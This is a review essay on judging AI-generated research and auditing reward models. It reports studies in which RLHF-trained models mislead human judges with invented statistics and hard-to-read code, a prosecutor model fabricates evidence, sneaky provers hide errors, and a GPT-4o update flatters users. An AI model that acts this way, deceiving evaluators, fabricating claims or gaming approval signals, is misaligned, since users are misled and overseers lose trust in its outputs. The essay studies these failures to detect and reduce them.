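The AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals even scored 12.5 points higher than the papers on presentation, but they scored 9 points lower on expected success. A grantmaker who had only a minute for each document and judged mostly by presentation would choose that model's proposals over the papers. Zhong and colleagues' reviewers avoided this mistake and rated even the DeepSeek proposals slightly lower overall, so experienced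 readers can distinguish presentation from expected success when asked about each separately.

Presentation was still somewhat informative, since average presentation and expected success had a correlation of about 0.74 across the six models. But most of this comes from Llama 4 Scout, which did badly on both, and the correlation among the other five models is only about 0.2. These numbers are rough because each model's average comes from just 16 proposals. They are consistent with presentation helping to identify some of the worst proposals but doing little to distinguish among the rest.

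The comparison puts the AI models at a disadvantage in two ways. The human papers describe completed work, and researchers seldom publish failed approaches, so the papers had a built-in advantage on feasibility and success. The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI models' proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-generated, and may have given the proposals lower scores as a result.

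Zhong and colleagues did not run the proposed experiments, so expected success is only a forecast. The gap in expected success was 26 points for proposals without a human counterpart, compared with 15 for proposals that matched a paper. They interpret the low ratings for proposals without a counterpart as a sign that these are weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. The ratings could instead reflect reviewers' distrust of unfamiliar plans, which would also explain the penalty for novelty in the medical school competition. Only running the experiments could show which explanation is right.

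### Judgments that an experiment can correct

AI models look much better when experiments decide the outcome. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models the same eight open-ended AI research problems. In each test, the model designed experiments, a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results, and the model chose what to try next. This continued until the model had used 40 hours on an advanced AI chip or 120 hours had passed. Twenty-four human experts worked on the same problems, at least two on each, and the best attempt at each became the standard.

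Sherburn defines a model's taste by how little experimental computing it needs to match the expert's score, so a model that needs half as much has twice the taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 on this scale, meaning it needed about 43% as much computing as the best human. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be slight or very large. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

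These results are compatible with the poor scores on the alignment proposals. In Sherburn's tests, a model can recover from a bad first guess because the next experiment shows that the idea was bad. Baig and colleagues' models had to choose between two plans without seeing any results, and a researcher's opinion determined the correct answer. Sherburn also chose the problem in advance, so the tests do not measure whether a model would choose a problem worth solving.

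Choosing a research problem may be harder than designing a study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong and colleagues found nearly the opposite: their models matched people on problems more often than on approaches. But the two studies covered different fields, and several of the models in the second were small or old. Matching the problem in a published paper is also much easier than finding a better question than an eminent scholar did.

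There is no obvious standard for judging which research questions are good. *TastyBench*, an early project by Mahajan and two collaborators, used the rate at which a paper gathers citations as its measure. Leading models predicted this rate badly from summaries of the papers, but the team suspects that citation rates are a flawed measure. If papers are cited partly because they are easy to follow, a model that learned to predict citation rates would learn to favor such papers too.

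Automated researchers have done well on alignment problems with measurable results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Since benchmarks determined the scores, an agent couldn't raise its score by describing a bad method well. It might still score well with a method that lowers the measured deception but leaves the model deceptive in situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

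### Automated research without an answer key

Many questions in alignment have no such benchmark. For example, nobody can yet test a future AI system to see how it might deceive its developers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating alignment research is most dangerous on questions like these, where human judgment is weak.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the danger depends on the evaluator. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of sound results and 30% of unsound ones. If she sees 100 results and half are sound, she accepts 40 sound and 15 unsound ones, so 27% of what she accepts is wrong. Now suppose AI agents send her 1,000 results and only a tenth are sound. Even if her accuracy stayed the same, she would accept 80 sound results and 270 unsound ones, so 77% of what she accepted would be wrong. If a test let through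 only 1% of the unsound results, she would accept nine of them along with the 80 sound ones, and about 10% would be wrong.

Her judgment is the same in the first two cases, but the share of sound work among the results she sees is different. Automation could raise or lower that share. If AI agents produce a larger share of sound work than people do, even a weak reviewer will accept fewer errors. The argument that automation is dangerous therefore depends on whether the agents' failures look like successes. The agents in the proposal studies seem to present ideas better than they plan experiments, which is concerning, but most of those models were far from the strongest available.

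Generating more proposals also doesn't seem to add much variety. When Zhong and colleagues increased two models' output by up to 17 times, the share of human ideas that the proposals matched levelled off far below the human level. A reviewer who receives thousands of proposals from one model may therefore see the same few mistakes many times, and a mistake that fools her once will probably fool her again. Human teams are more likely to make different mistakes from one another.

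People have the same difficulty judging one another's alignment research, as the 53% agreement shows, and nobody concludes that humans should stop doing it. But human research is slow enough for colleagues to discuss a surprising result, try to build on it and sometimes find that it was wrong. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study discovered during discussion that they had misread a proposal. One of them would need more than four working weeks to read and discuss 1,000 proposals at ten minutes each.

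Carrying out a random sample of proposals, including some that the evaluators rejected, would be one way to test how far to trust such judgments. For empirical work, this would measure how often evaluators approve ideas that fail and reject ideas that would have succeeded, though most of the money would go to ideas that someone thought were poor. For questions about future systems, even a completed project may only give reviewers another argument to judge.

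## Audits of preference data and reward models

An audit of preference data or a reward model estimates how much each feature of an answer, such as its length, adds to the answer's chance of being preferred. Auditors can analyze records of raters' choices or use a reward model to score any pair of answers they choose.

### One pair of answers in numbers

Suppose auditors ask raters to compare two answers to a question about resetting a router, one with steps that work and one with steps that don't. When the two answers look alike, raters pick the working one 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that links reward scores to choices in RLHF, the working answer therefore scores ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10 points, higher. The auditors also show raters a single answer in two formats, a numbered list and a paragraph. Raters pick the list 60% of the time, so the list format adds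 ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41 points.

If the wrong answer is a list and the right one is a paragraph, the right answer's lead shrinks to 0.69 points, and it wins 1/(1 + e^−0.69), or 67%, of the comparisons. The list raises the wrong answer's chance of winning from 25% to 33%. If the right answer is the list instead, its lead grows to 1.50 points and it wins 82%.

Pairs of responses that differ in one feature give the cleanest estimates, but someone has to write them. Auditors can instead run a regression on choices that raters have already made, giving each feature its own term and finding the weights that best fit the choices. This works for features that software can measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text.

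Correctness is much harder to count, and a regression that leaves it out will attribute some of its effect to other features. Suppose that when only one of two answers has a list, the answer with the list is correct 80% of the time. That answer will then win 72% of these comparisons, and the regression will estimate the list's value at 0.95 points, more than twice its true value.

### Five features tested one at a time

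Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differed in list structure, length, jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each original answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both answers in a pair were rewrites. Four open reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored 100 pairs for each feature. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote was taken as the human preference.

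| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Pairs on which they disagreed | Reward models' rate after retraining | Disagreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About the same | 13% | Down 10 points | Up 5 points |
| Length | 60% | 34% | 26–44% | Down 15 | Down 3 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 21% | Over 50% | Down 26 | Down 17 |
| Flattery | Just under 50% | About 50% | 41% | Down 8 | Up 4 |
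| Vagueness | 61% | 10–20% | Over 50% | Down 30 | Down 23 |

The two ranges are estimates based on the paper's averages across all five features.

Reward models and people agreed about lists, which help readers find and compare the parts of an answer. Jargon makes an answer harder to follow and adds only an impression of expertise. In one of the paper's examples, "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis". People rejected the versions with jargon about four times in five, much as Oppenheimer's students marked down writing with needlessly long words.

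The reward models scored the jargon version higher slightly less than half the time, so they failed to penalise jargon but did not favour it. If they had picked jargon at the same rate but independently of people's preferences, their rankings would have differed from people's on about 49% of pairs. The rankings differed on more than half, so the scores gave no useful information about when readers would welcome a technical term.

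The training data probably explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54% of the time, probably because people who know a subject also use its vocabulary. Training on those choices doesn't teach a reward model to penalize jargon used without knowledge of the subject.

Vague answers touch on many aspects of a question without saying much about any of them. They can be easy to follow, but they give a reader little to check. The researchers themselves judged the answer pairs used to test vagueness, because the questions required expertise. They knew what they were testing, so their judgments may have exaggerated how much humans dislike vagueness.

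Human raters chose the longer version only a third of the time, whereas the NeurIPS evaluators preferred padded reviews. The NeurIPS evaluators each saw one version, while these raters saw both side by side and could notice that the extra words added little. The result for flattery may also depend on the setting, because the raters were reading replies to someone else's opinion and a user might respond more warmly to praise of their own. AI judges chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time.

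Human judgments of single pairs are noisy. The paper's agreement rates imply that its three raters were unanimous on about 57% of the vagueness pairs, but on only 22% of the flattery pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous on 25% of pairs, though the paper's raters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Even so, the majority's choice on any one length pair is close to arbitrary, and no retraining could make a reward model match it reliably. The overall rate of 34% is more trustworthy because it averages over many pairs.

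To retrain the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the answer annotators had rejected. They then trained the models on 500 to 1,000 of these altered pairs per feature. The models' disagreement with people fell clearly for jargon and vagueness, but the changes for the other three features could be due to chance. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

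The method teaches a reward model to treat a feature as a sign of the worse answer, whether or not the feature helps readers, so it is better suited to jargon than to lists. Before the retraining, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did. Afterwards, they chose lists about 10 percentage points less often than people did.

### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

A corrected reward model can pass an audit and still train a language model badly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that when developers stop rewarding one irrelevant feature, training may push the model towards another.

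Suppose that before training, a model is equally likely to write either of two equally good answers, one long and cautious, the other short and confident. The reward model gives the long answer 1 point for its length and the short answer 0.8 points for its confidence. With β = 0.5 in the formula for the training optimum, the trained model writes the confident answer 40% of the time. If the developers remove the point for length, that rises to 83%, because the length bonus was offsetting the confidence bonus. Caution takes extra words, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging.

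Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect by training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with three strengths of length penalty and four runs of each. The strongest penalty cut the average answer to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), from 204 with no penalty, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence where they had started, so the penalty caused these changes.

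The evidence that rewarding confidence made the model less accurate is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only four points, and a length penalty could reduce accuracy directly, for instance by cutting facts the model would otherwise have recalled while working out its answer. Flattery did not change significantly.

They also prove that no audit of a fixed set of answers can rule out such a failure, even if the auditors know the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and audit data, which differ only in the language model that the developers start from. The correction succeeds in one case. In another, it improves quality but worsens a bias it didn't target. In the remaining two it fails, either by shifting the model to a different bias or by removing something useful. The audit can't distinguish these cases because training moves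 a model towards answers that may be rare in the audited set.

Researchers can check a correction to a reward model by training a model on the corrected reward, or at least by using the reward model to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring both quality and the features they didn't mean to change. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward model biases and found none that reported all of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't report it either, because they tested only the reward models they had retrained on altered pairs.

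An audit can miss a length bias when it pools answers to different prompts. In a re-test of one published correction, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all the prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. A trained model answers one prompt at a time, so the pooled figure was the wrong one to check.

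### Length and formatting in public rankings

Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects preference data on a large scale. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group then running the site, describes a second ranking that includes terms for length, headers, bold text and lists in the fit. Each term is the difference between the two answers' values for that feature divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count for more when both answers are short than when both are long.

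In LMSYS's regression, length had a weight of 0.249, and the three kinds of formatting had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If a unit is one standard deviation, a one-unit advantage in length raises a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because formatted answers also tend to be longer and the regression attributed some of the effect of length to lists.

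| Model in August 2024 | Rank from votes alone | Rank with length and formatting controlled |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Arena voters seem to prefer longer answers, while people in the paired test mostly chose the shorter version. This may be because the test pairs were meant to differ only in length, whereas longer Arena answers often contain more information. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which may be both longer and better. The regression can't separate the effect of length from that of quality, so controlling for length may also penalise models for being thorough.

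In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, while the number of emoji had almost no effect of its own.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

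The site's organisers, by then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and they changed their policies. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta did not mention that the score didn't apply to the freely available model.

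Controlling for length and formatting lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, so these features explain little of the gap to 32nd place. Tone probably explains some of the rest, because the model fell when Chen and colleagues also controlled for tone and emoji. The tuned version may also have given better answers to the kinds of questions voters ask. Ranks exaggerate the difference because many models had nearly equal scores.

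In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competing developer. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates that score through luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. New votes do remove the effect of luck, but any advantage from a style voters consistently like would remain.

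### Whether style should count

LMArena's broader reply, reported by The Decoder, was that if testing helps developers "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is a good argument when the preference is for formatting. In the paired test, people chose the structured version about nine times in ten, and someone following instructions while working with their hands has good reason to want numbered steps. A ranking that ignored such formatting would leave out part of what makes an answer useful.

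The right correction also depends on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site, renamed again, found that style had different effects in answers based on web searches, and in August 2025 it made the ranking without style adjustments the default for them. Other corrections are easier to defend. In May 2026 the site began to adjust for voters' tendency, in one type of comparison, to choose the answer on the left. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, which affects convenience but isn't evidence that an answer is right.

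The argument for trusting preferences is weaker when voters don't check what they read. Surge AI, which sells data services and has a commercial interest in criticising free votes, describes a voter who preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. Surge AI blames the answer's confident tone, but one vote doesn't show why the voter chose that answer or how often such mistakes happen.

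### Audits without an answer key

Most of these audits compare one evaluator with another. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the human majority as correct when they measure disagreement, so a reward model that copied every mistake the majority made would get a perfect score. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on Arena votes where people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. This is a good way to find reward models that simply favour longer answers, but some of those voters may have rejected the better answer.

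*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids the problem by using grade-school mathematics. Its researchers had a model pad correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. They count length as a bias only when it leads the reward model to prefer a wrong solution to a right one.

An audit can show that raters prefer a research plan when it is presented as a list, but not whether the plans they choose are more likely to work. To test whether good presentation hides errors, auditors could insert a known error into a sound plan, improve the flawed version's presentation, and see whether raters still prefer the original. Errors that researchers make by accident may be harder to spot than planted ones.

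## What models learn when approval is the reward

Researchers also train language models and then compare what people accept with what is true, because audits can't show what a model will learn to do for approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind with human judges, though a reanalysis has since cast doubt on much of it.

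### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a small language model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers. It chose an answer and argued for it. In the programming task, another small model wrote programs to solve difficult problems, which had an average of 34 tests each.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages, and the other was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human judgments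 almost as closely (0.59) as the judges' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

Human judges then assessed answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a reading passage, and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

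| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for the first reading model and 18.3 points for programming. People judging the first reading model after training were wrong more than half the time.

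The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they don't seem to have become careless. With only ten students, though, the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

Training arguably made the reading model's wrong answers easier to follow. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards, it argued consistently for its choice and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations that judges found convincing.

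By contrast, the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled branching. In one example, the original model's program passed 58% of the tests, but its error was in a clearly separate function where judges could find it. The trained model's program passed 27%, but its nested loops were so hard to read that judges relied on a few tests of their own, and it passed them all.

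The result shows that persuasiveness can rise while legibility falls, so approval did not simply select for legibility. But the programming reward came from running two tests, and nobody had to read the code, so readability had no weight. A reward based on people's reading of the code might have favoured clearer programs.

### What the reanalysis found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment. When they ran the original code for the reading task, the reward rose and accuracy slipped, as reported. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This made the researchers suspicious, so they read the code closely.

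They found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened ones. A reader who got every answerable question right and guessed on the others would therefore have scored only 56–57%, so correctness had almost no room to improve.

The reward models had even less information, because their input contained the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. Their scores could reflect whether an argument sounded like a correct one, but not whether it matched the story. In the worked model of selection, this means cov(q,S), the covariance between quality and score, is close to zero. The formula for RLHF then predicts no gain in correctness, however strong the optimization, while any feature that makes an argument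 sound good can keep increasing.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with a general reward model after fixing these bugs. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing. Reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. They found no support for the original claim in this setting.

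In another run, they kept the newer model but put the missing-text bugs back, and accuracy stayed near chance. They conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared, because they define it as rising reward with falling accuracy. That definition is too lenient, since the original complaint was that approval rose while correctness stayed flat. The run does show that most of the difference between 50% and 72% comes from the missing text, not the older model.

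The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A tight limit encourages dense code, so the loss of readability might come from the limit and have little to do with approval. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model to test this.

Wen and colleagues reportedly replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also judge without seeing everything. This reply has some merit, since a grantmaker with half an hour can't check an applicant's pilot data either. But the original paper did not mention the shortened passages and presented its method as standard RLHF. These reward models were also given none of the evidence, while even a hurried reader sees some of it.

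The reanalysis gives no reason to doubt that people with the passage at hand accepted 65–70% of the trained models' wrong answers, but it narrows what that result shows. A model trained for the approval of an evaluator who can't see the evidence may learn to fool people who can see it but have only three minutes to look. The experiment is much weaker evidence about what happens when developers give their reward models the relevant text. The reanalysis is also limited, since it repeated only one of the three training set-ups and used no human judges. Each corrected run needed eight high-end chips for about three days, which was a lot for an academic group.

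Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users, a different source of feedback from paid raters.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed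 too much attention to short-term feedback.

The update did well in automated evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style. No test measured sycophancy before release. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

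This is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment would be. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including changes to the model's memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal.

The release decision itself favoured what was easy to understand. The managers trusted a clear number from the user trial over the vague unease of a few experts, but the unease turned out to be more reliable. OpenAI has since said that it will let such judgments block a launch even when the measured results look good, and that it will test for sycophancy directly. Because testers' hunches are sometimes wrong, this policy would also delay some harmless updates.

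### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that training models to persuade made them less accurate. We would expect the opposite if good arguments won people's approval more easily than bad ones. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. An AI fact-checker then rated 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

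One of the study's methods closely resembles selection by a reward model. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the AI write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the highest-scoring one. Among open models, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Training the models to imitate persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but produced no detectable gain in persuasion.

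The trade-off was larger between two commercial versions of GPT-4o. The version from March 2025, a month before the withdrawn update, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between them, so the drop in accuracy may be unrelated to persuasion.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them more information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Of eight strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, but it reduced the share of the March version's claims that were accurate to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across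 all conditions. People in those conversations therefore received about three times as many accurate claims as average and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. People apparently gave credit for the amount of information, much as the NeurIPS evaluators did for padded reviews. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of ones it knows well. Each claim is easy to follow, but a listener can hardly check 22 of them in a conversation that typically lasts nine minutes.

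Changing a political opinion isn't a mistake in itself, and these participants had no duty to check anything. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting with clearer standards of evidence. Models played the prosecutor in criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts were fairly easy to identify. An AI juror gave its probability of conviction after each of three rounds, and the prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the total change in that probability.

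When a juror started at a 10% probability of guilt, Qwen3-8B, a small model, raised that estimate by 37 points before training and by 86 points, to 96%, after it. The number of claims it fabricated rose from about one per case to more than six. After training, a smaller model fabricated evidence in 73% of cases when the juror began undecided and in nearly all cases when the juror began doubtful.

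The same AI model served as both the juror and the auditor that counted fabrications. It could identify invented evidence when the researchers asked it to look, yet as a juror it was persuaded in cases full of invented evidence. A capable model used as a judge may therefore not take into account everything it is able to notice.

Unlike in the political conversations, the falsehoods themselves may have helped. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change its mind were among the tactics most strongly associated with a shift towards conviction, even after Wei and colleagues adjusted for the strength of each case. One more doubtful statistic seldom settles a political argument the way an invented witness can settle a trial. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, so honest tactics were available, but the reward didn't favour them over dishonest ones.

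Wei and colleagues tried to make the model more honest by listing the forbidden tactics in its instructions and giving it examples of honest persuasion to imitate. Both helped at first, but much of the benefit wore off as training continued. They also taught the model to recognise fabricated evidence. It learned to do this almost perfectly but used about as many dishonest tactics as before.

Penalizing each dishonest tactic in the reward worked better, cutting the number of such tactics by more than half. But the models' persuasiveness grew by only about a quarter, compared with three quarters or more when training rewarded only persuasion. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model improved this trade-off somewhat. The penalty depended on an auditor with a complete list of the evidence, which reviewers of a research proposal don't have. All the trained models were small, and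 no human jurors took part, so larger models and human audiences might behave differently.

### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

A fixed verifier may have blind spots that a model learns to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues try to remove these blind spots by training the verifier and the model in turn. In each round of their prover-verifier game, a small verifier first learns from an answer key to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems. A much larger model, the prover, then plays a helpful or sneaky role, assigned at random. The helpful prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution, and the sneaky prover earns one for convincing it with an incorrect solution. The sneaky solutions become training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

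The game also helped people judge solutions, although no human judgments went into the training. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors when judging the work of a model trained only for correct answers as when judging less optimised solutions. After several rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics.

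Training with the prover-verifier game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put final accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with correctness training, which implies a starting point near 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

In another version of the experiment, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for getting a high score from the verifier. In the early rounds it learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. As the verifiers learned from these failures, the prover generally took longer to find new ones, and some of the larger verifiers resisted it for the entire run. But people became no better at judging the prover's solutions. A verifier that keeps learning can therefore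 make approval a safer reward without making the work clearer to people, though the human test was a pilot study with design flaws.

The size of the verifier also mattered. The main results used a verifier whose initial training took about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable and produced weak, unclear provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. They can't rule out that better settings would have helped, and nobody has worked out which size of verifier best represents a human reader.

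A less welcome side effect is that the sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot with each round, at least in the same kind of flawed pilot study. Unlike the verifier, people are not retrained after every round. A developer who used this method would end up with a model trained to hide mistakes as well as one trained to explain itself.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only for correct answers and can write in any style. A translator must then rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. Training raises the translator's reward for a convincing solution when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong.

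The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A single model trained in the older way scored 22.3%. The translated solutions also became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge them more accurately. They suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. If so, some of the lost accuracy was not caused by making solutions legible. A translation also may not describe how the solver reached its answer, which limits its use for monitoring.

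Both versions of the game use an answer key throughout training, but research proposals don't have one. Training on the game could therefore teach a model to write clear proposals only if the habit of writing clearly carries over from tasks that have answer keys. Neither study tested this.

### Persuasion with an opponent

Debate needs no answer key because a model earns approval by defeating an opponent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions from the same reading data set that Wen and colleagues used. Two copies of an AI model read a science-fiction story, then spent three rounds arguing for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge could not see the story and was told to trust only the quotations that software had marked as matching it exactly.

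For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Others had only the question and the two answers.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story scored about 92%. People's confidence in their verdicts on debates helped predict whether they were right. They were correct on 94% of the questions they judged with at least 75% confidence, about two thirds of the total. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not make them more accurate.

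Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having each write up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Like the judge, that model hadn't read the story, and no step in the process used the correct answer. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did.

The formula they use to rate debaters, borrowed from chess, shows what has to happen for persuasion to help. Let C be a debater's rating when it defends the correct answer and W its rating when it defends the wrong one. The judge then picks the correct answer with probability

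1 / (1 + 10^((W − C)/400))

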